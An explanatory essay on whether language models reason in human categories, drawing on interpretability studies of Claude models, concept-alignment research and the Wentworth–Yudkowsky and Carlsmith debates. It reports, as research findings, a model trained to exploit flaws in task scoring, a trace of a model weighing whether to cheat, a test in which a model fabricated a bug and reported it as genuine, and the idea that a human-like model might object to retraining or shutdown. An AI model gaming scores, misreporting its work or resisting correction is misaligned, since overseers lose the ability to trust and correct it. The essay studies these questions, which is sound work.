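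Liu and colleagues prove that COAT works under certain conditions, and report good results on seven benchmarks and in case studies that include customer reviews and brain tumours. But *Revealing Multimodal Causality with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a version of COAT adapted to combined pictures and text found few factors and didn't determine the direction of the links between them.

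COAT imports human categories when its model proposes factors. The model proposes "noise" because people complain about noisy kettles and have a word for it. This is a great advantage when people have already found the right categories, because the model needs far fewer examples than a search through raw data and its factors come with names the seller can understand. Chalupka's program produced four unnamed groups of maps, and the researchers could call one of them El Niño only because they recognised it.

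The drawback appears when people haven't found the right categories. If a language model were trained only on medical writing from before anyone distinguished LDL from HDL, it might well propose cholesterol as a factor in heart disease. Total cholesterol could pass the statistical check by helping to predict who falls ill, even though it mixes two substances with different effects. COAT would detect that some patients remained unexplained, but the check can only reject bad proposals, so any better category would have to come from the model. The model would probably propose other things that doctors wrote about, such as age or smoking.

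A model can describe something that has no name, such as "warm water that reaches unusually far west", but it would need a reason to think of this and a way to recognise it in the data. Raw measurements also limit what a program can find. No program could have found the tuberculosis bacterium in a list of symptoms, but one with microscope images might have found a group of patients that no doctor had yet described.

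Chalupka's method may already have gone beyond the usual category of El Niño. When the researchers asked for more groups, the program divided its El Niño maps into smaller and smaller sets. Climate scientists suspect that there are several types of El Niño, and a language model trained on their papers could propose those types as variables. If the program's divisions differ from these types, the model could not have learned them from existing text.

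## Do language models reason and pursue goals in human categories, or only talk in them?

A model may be able to explain why weeds grow back after digging and still plan a garden without using the category "weed". To test whether a model uses a human category, researchers look inside it for something that corresponds to the category, then alter that and see what else changes.

### How a model arranges its words

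Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, looked for human categories in the Gemma and Llama 3 models. They took more than 900 categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, such as "dog" under "mammal" under "animal". For each category, they tried to find a vector that would make the model more likely to name a member of that category without changing anything else.

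Suppose a model completing "I have a" gives "dog" a probability of 10%, "tiger" 2%, "car" 20% and "flower" 10%, with the rest going to other words that don't name animals. Adding the "animal" vector might make every animal word four times as likely relative to the other words. Once the probabilities add up to 100% again, "dog" has about 29% and "tiger" 6%, so "dog" is still five times as likely as "tiger". "Car" falls to about 15% and "flower" to 7%, so "car" is still twice as likely as "flower".

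Going from "animal" to "mammal" should then make the model more specific without changing how strongly it favours animals, so the step from the "animal" vector to the "mammal" vector should be at a right angle to the "animal" vector. If "animal" is (2, 0) and "mammal" is (2, 1), the step is (0, 1). Multiplying the matching numbers in "animal" and the step, then adding, gives 2 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, so the two are at a right angle. Park and colleagues report that the models fit this pattern, and that neighbouring categories such as mammals, birds, fish and reptiles form the corners of a solid figure.

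*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that these right angles and figures appear almost everywhere, even where they shouldn't. The solid figures, at least, are weak evidence, because almost any four points in space form the corners of one. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on exact right angles. Even word2vec, an older program that learns only which words occur near each other, separates broad categories and then narrower ones within them, and language models do much the same.

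The word2vec result supports the idea that models inherit the hierarchy from people's sentences. But it is poor evidence that models rely on the hierarchy to reason, because word2vec can't reason. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) also notes that Park and colleagues examined only the part of the model that turns its internal state into scores for words. Their results may therefore describe how a model chooses its words rather than how it reaches a conclusion.

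### Swapping a spider for an ant

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked at earlier stages of processing in several Claude models. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they calculated which change in internal activity would make the model more likely to say that word, immediately or later. Averaging these changes over a thousand passages gave them a direction in the model's internal activity for each word. They could then measure how active a direction was, or swap one for another.

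Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". Before it answers, the model's internal direction for "spider" becomes active, though the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When researchers replaced this direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". Across 50 questions of this kind, a swap produced the answer that fit the new word 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

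Swapping the animal directions took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer directions, typically by about 17% of its depth. The model apparently identified the animal first and then used it to find the number of legs. The timing is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" direction contained some of the "8" direction, in which case the swap would have changed the answer without changing any reasoning.

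A category that a model relies on should be useful for more than one question. Replacing the model's internal direction for "France" with the one for "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Researchers tried such swaps on 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The model's top answer matched the new word in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Most failures occurred when the original word's direction had been only weakly active, so the model may have been representing the thing in some other way.

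The models also seem to represent categories as groups. After a model read eight animal names in a list, the most active directions were for animal words, including names that came later in the list. When colours followed, the directions for animal words became less active within a few words.

Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten most active word directions at each point in the text, except those for words the model was about to say. In the most severe version, the model could answer almost none of the two-step questions, but it could still judge whether a review was positive and pick the odd one out. If a model can pick the odd one out without the representations it uses to reason in steps, a human-like score on that test is weak evidence that the model relies on human categories to reason.

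### Work done without words

Models do some of their work without activating any word for it. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with a fixed line width and started new lines in about the right places. No number words were active, and swapping any count in the forties for one in the sixties made no difference. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, number words became active and the model answered "46". The same swap changed the answer to "65". The model evidently had the line length in two forms, and it used the one that didn't involve number words to decide where to break the line.

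The word directions account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's internal activity. Much of the rest seems to handle grammar and keep track of the text, which people also do without putting it into words.

A language model can do arithmetic one way and explain it in human terms that don't match. In 2025 Anthropic reported how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the approximate total while another worked out the last digit, and combining the two gave 95. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, as schoolchildren learn to do. It could have learned that explanation from text.

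Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 a longer calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The directions for 21, 42 and 49 became active in that order, so the model went through the steps a person would. The two results are compatible, because a model can go from one familiar number to the next while doing each individual sum by a method nobody taught it.

### Finding only what has a name

Any method that describes a model's activity in human words may exaggerate how human its categories are. Gurnee and colleagues' method has one direction for each item in the vocabulary, so it can only find categories that have names. They acknowledge that even "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a model's input, shows up as two separate words. Even if many of a model's categories had no human name, the method would still describe them with the closest words in the vocabulary.

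Other methods first find recurring patterns in a model's activity, and then a person or another model names each pattern based on the passages that activate it most. Suppose a pattern is active in 1,000 passages, and a researcher names it "weeds" because the 20 strongest are all about weeds. If 600 of the passages are about other unwelcome things, such as junk mail and mice, the name fits only 40% of them. The model's category may be closer to "things that keep coming back after you get rid of them".

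Altering the model's activity partly guards against misleading labels, because such labels should lead to wrong predictions about what will change. Gurnee and colleagues also ran a test that didn't start from words. For 90 two-step questions, they represented the unstated middle step, such as China, by averaging the model's activity over passages that implied it in different ways. They then split this representation into a part that word directions could account for, usually 10 to 15% of its variation, and the remainder.

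Swapping the part of the representation made of words changed the answer as expected 61% of the time. Swapping the rest did so 28% of the time, and only 6% when the researchers stopped it from affecting the relevant word directions. In these questions, the model reasoned mostly with the small part of the representation that matches human words. But the researchers chose questions whose middle step has an ordinary name and whose answer is a word, so we can't tell from them how often a model solves a problem using a category that people have never named.

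John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in 2025 that people will need new words for some of what models represent, because existing words describe human concepts. As a demonstration, they taught a model new words that controlled how long or how varied its answers were. This shows that people can use a new word to control something inside a model. But people already understand length and variety, so these words don't name categories foreign to them.

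### What training on tasks does to a category

Pretraining rewards a model for grouping things as writers do, while reinforcement learning rewards it for results. Suppose a gardening robot is rewarded for the carrots it grows, and its bed contains 20 plants that any gardener would call weeds. Ten have deep roots, and each will reduce the harvest by five carrots if it stays. The other ten are harmless. Pulling up a plant takes time worth one carrot.

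If the robot removes every weed, it saves 50 carrots and loses 20, a gain of 30. If it removes only the weeds with deep roots, it gains 40. Reinforcement therefore favours the narrower category, whether or not gardeners have a word for it. The robot's rewards don't depend on what it calls anything, so it might go on using the word "weed" as gardeners do while acting on the narrower category.

There seem to be few direct measurements of whether this happens in language models. The best-known sign of change comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train it to solve problems, without first showing it examples of written reasoning. Its reasoning became hard to read and began to mix languages. For the next version, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance.

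Mixing languages doesn't require forming new categories. Someone who switches between English and Chinese in the middle of a proof can still mean the same thing by "prime number" in both. Models can also use one category across languages. When Gurnee and colleagues asked a model in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the English word "big" was active inside it. Replacing that internal "big" with "long" changed the model's answer to the Chinese word for "long".

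A stranger example comes from a reasoning trace published by OpenAI, in which a model repeated phrases such as "they parted illusions" and "disclaim marinade" while considering whether to cheat on a task. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, quoted the trace in a December 2025 talk and considers it unclear what to make of it. The words may have acquired a new use that helped the model, or they may be clutter that training never discouraged. Researchers could replace the phrases with others and see whether the model's decisions changed.

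Gurnee and colleagues made a more direct measurement by comparing a Claude model before and after post-training. Both versions of the model read a message from someone who had taken Tylenol and whose pain was gone. The dose was a normal 1,000 mg in one version of the message and a dangerous 8,000 mg in the other. When the post-trained model reached the words about the pain, "safe" was active for the lower dose and "dangerous" for the higher one. Before post-training, words such as "pain" and "feels" were active at that point for both doses.

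The base model and the post-trained model both had words such as "grief" and "sorry" active while replying to nine messages that mentioned a bereavement, but only the post-trained model also had them active while reading the messages. Post-training seems to have changed when the model uses these categories more than which categories it has.

They also examined a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in how its programming tasks were scored. Even before reinforcement, training on documents that described such cheating made words such as "fake" and "secretly" active when the model began to answer ordinary programming requests. Reinforcement on the tasks made these words more active, and later safety training only partly reversed this. Here, reinforcement strengthened a human category instead of replacing it.

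The researchers chose in advance which words to look for, and their method can't detect a category that has no name. If the training also gave the model a new way of grouping programs, such as by how easy their tests are to fool, these results wouldn't reveal it.

### Working out what Alice wants

To do what people value, a model has to know what they mean by the words they use to express their values. Rane and colleagues argue that people and AI systems must therefore share concepts before they can share values. Young children often think a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after seeing the same amount poured into both. Such a child and an adult may both want to share the juice fairly but disagree about who got more.

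*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) formalises the argument using inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer infers what people want from what they do. In the paper's example, Alice wants coffee and can go to a bakery or a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. If she doesn't realise the building is unlocked, she will go to the restaurant even if she prefers the bakery.

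Suppose an observer sees Alice make three trips. On two of them the bakery is in the courtyard, and she goes to the restaurant. On the third the bakery is on the street, and she goes there. When she thinks she can reach both places, she chooses the one she prefers 95% of the time. The probabilities of her three choices are then:

| Alice prefers | Knows the building is unlocked | Probability of her choices |
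|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.002 |
| Bakery | No | 1 × 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 |
| Restaurant | Yes | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.045 |
| Restaurant | No | 1 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 |

An observer who assumes that Alice knows about the building considers only the two rows marked "Yes" and is 95% sure she prefers the restaurant. An observer who starts by treating all four rows as equally likely is about 91% sure she prefers the bakery.

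Rane and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated mazes, where some walkers didn't notice gaps in the walls. One walker preferred a goal she could reach in only one of three mazes. A program that inferred only preferences was confidently wrong about hers, but one that also inferred what she had noticed was right.

They also give a limit on how much worse an observer can do by ignoring the person's own picture of the situation:

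γ × R / (1 − γ)² × D

R is the largest possible reward, and D measures how far the person's picture differs from reality. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its value a reward keeps if it comes one step later. The factor γ/(1 − γ)² rises from 90 when γ is 0.9 to 9,900 when γ is 0.99. Errors can therefore be much larger when the person plans far ahead, though the formula gives only the worst case.

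The researchers then showed the same walks to 100 people. In the difficult case, 70% correctly inferred which goal the walker preferred, and 98 or 99% did so in the other three. People's answers had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the program that inferred both things and 0.76 with the other program's, but each correlation is based on only four scenarios. The instructions told people that a walker who overlooked the gaps might think a goal was out of reach, so the experiment shows that people can reason this way when told of the possibility, but not how often they do so unprompted.

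The results support a weaker claim than the paper's title. The successful program represents the maze correctly and infers that the walker's view of it is different. The example of Alice is also more about knowledge than concepts, because she knows what an unlocked building is but doesn't realise that this building is unlocked. An observer has to represent people's concepts to work out what they want, but it doesn't have to think in them. A model trained on text should be fairly good at this, since it has to predict text by writers with many different views.

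### Do human concepts survive translation?

A system can represent people's concepts only if it can express them in its own terms. John Wentworth and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about whether very powerful AI systems could do this. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that an AI "doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth describes Yudkowsky's view as a rejection of the natural abstraction hypothesis and traces most of their other disagreements to this one.

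Wentworth first supposes, with Yudkowsky, that people build goal-pursuing systems far more capable than themselves, and that no human concept translates well into the systems' own terms. Such a system can't reliably follow instructions, because it can't represent what the words mean. If one of its goals is to keep humans around, it will apply its own concept of "humans", and may replace us with something that fits the concept but takes fewer resources to maintain. Wentworth thinks near-certain disaster is a reasonable forecast in that case, and he gives the case a probability of perhaps 10 to 20%.

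He calls this version oversimplified and expects the real problem to be that a translation exists but is very long. Suppose "human" takes 20 bits to specify in one system's terms and 2,000 in another's. If trainers teach the concept by saying which of two answers is better, each comparison provides at most one bit, so they would need at least 20 comparisons for the first system and 2,000 for the second. If they left part of the concept unspecified, the system could learn that part incorrectly.

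Yudkowsky replied that how well such a system's concepts match ours depends on the kind of concept. He wouldn't be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in it, since electrons are part of the world it has to predict. He expects a poorer match for concepts about what one can do with things, and the poorest for concepts that depend on how the thinker itself works, such as "easy to understand". A system that doesn't experience effort might instead classify problems by which of seven methods solves them. He thinks human values and corrigibility (roughly, the willingness to let people correct you or shut you down) also depend on how the thinker works.

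One commenter objected that a system has to predict people as well as electrons. People act on what they find easy and on what they say they value, so a system that models people well should have concepts for both. This is especially plausible for a model trained to predict what people write.

But Yudkowsky could accept this and still doubt that the system would use the concept for its own purposes, just as an astronomer can learn to apply the category "Leo" without relying on it. The experiments on Claude show current models reasoning with human categories such as "spider" and "China". That counts against his 2022 description as an account of today's language models, but he expected these kinds of concept to match best. Wentworth thinks the systems he worries about will probably need another advance as large as the one that made current language models possible.

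Yudkowsky also doubts that current training methods can reliably make a system pursue what its builders intended, even if it has a concept that matches the human one. He suspects that more of the disagreement is about this, but Wentworth replied that he doesn't expect current methods to do this either.

### Knowing what honesty is

A con artist has to understand trust well to exploit it. A language model might likewise have a detailed category of honesty without having honesty as a goal.

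Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, argue that even a model with no training in good behaviour grasps morality. Like Piantadosi and Hill, they define a concept by its connections with other things, which a model can learn from text. Fairness, for example, is connected with effort, reward and impartiality, and the model would also learn people's disagreements about it. They conclude that such a model is already aligned with human values "in concept". If they are right, the model knows what people mean by "fair", but knowing this gives it no reason to be fair.

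An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues suggests how a category can begin to affect what a model does. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 unfinished tasks, interrupted it with questions, such as what the most honest next step would be, and trained it to reply with a reflection on ethical principles. They didn't train it to continue the tasks. When they tested it, they didn't interrupt it or ask it to reflect.

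One test cast the model as an assistant that had failed to find a software bug, planted one itself, and had to report on its progress. Another model scored the reports from 0 for admitting the fabrication to 1 for presenting the bug as genuine. Training lowered the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. After training, the model's internal representations of words such as "honestly" and "truth" were more active before it wrote anything, and removing the directions that represent 176 such words raised the score back to 0.22. Removing them from the model as it was before this training made no difference.

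The model had produced the training examples itself, so even before training it could write these reflections when the researchers supplied the principles. It therefore had the category of honesty, but this had little influence on its reports until after training. In a second test, on resisting instructions to mislead users, removing the words reversed only part of the improvement. These results distinguish being able to apply a category from acting on it, but neither shows that the model values honesty for its own sake.

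### Motives made from human text

Carlsmith considers whether training on human text also makes a model's motives more human. He was responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods will produce systems with a complicated mix of strange drives. They compare this with evolution, which selected people for having descendants but gave them desires they can satisfy just as well while using contraception.

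Carlsmith points out that evolution couldn't make our ancestors want genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it, whereas a language model already has concepts of honesty and helpfulness before post-training starts, so these can become motives. He also mentions experiments in which training a model to write bad code made it behave badly in general, as if it had concluded that it was a bad character. If so, the model generalised through a human category of person, which would make both good and bad behaviour easier to spread.

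He doesn't regard this as settled. Models are built very differently from people and sometimes behave in ways that no person would. For example, an image model may label a slightly altered picture of a gorilla as a school bus. Human-like motives might not be safe either. A person in a model's position might reasonably object to being retrained or shut down at will, and most people wouldn't trust any human with unlimited power.

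Carlsmith's main reply is that a system's motives don't have to match human ones exactly. He imagines a "shmonest" person, who refuses a slightly different set of actions than an honest person would. Such a person might still be safe to deal with, because the differences may never come up where they matter.

An audience member objected that this becomes less likely if a system searches hard for the best plan. Suppose its category of honest plans agrees with ours 99% of the time. If it considers one ordinary plan, there is a 1% chance that we would classify the plan differently. If it generates 1,000 plans and chooses the most profitable one it counts as honest, we would classify around ten of the 1,000 differently. It may count some dishonest plans as honest, and if deceit is more profitable, it may well choose one of those.

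Carlsmith agrees that search is a reason to worry. He hopes developers can train systems to reject dishonest actions, as a principled person does, instead of searching for the most honest action. A system that pursues a distant goal could still look for ways around its own refusals, so it would have to refuse the nearby alternatives too. He isn't sure this would be hard.
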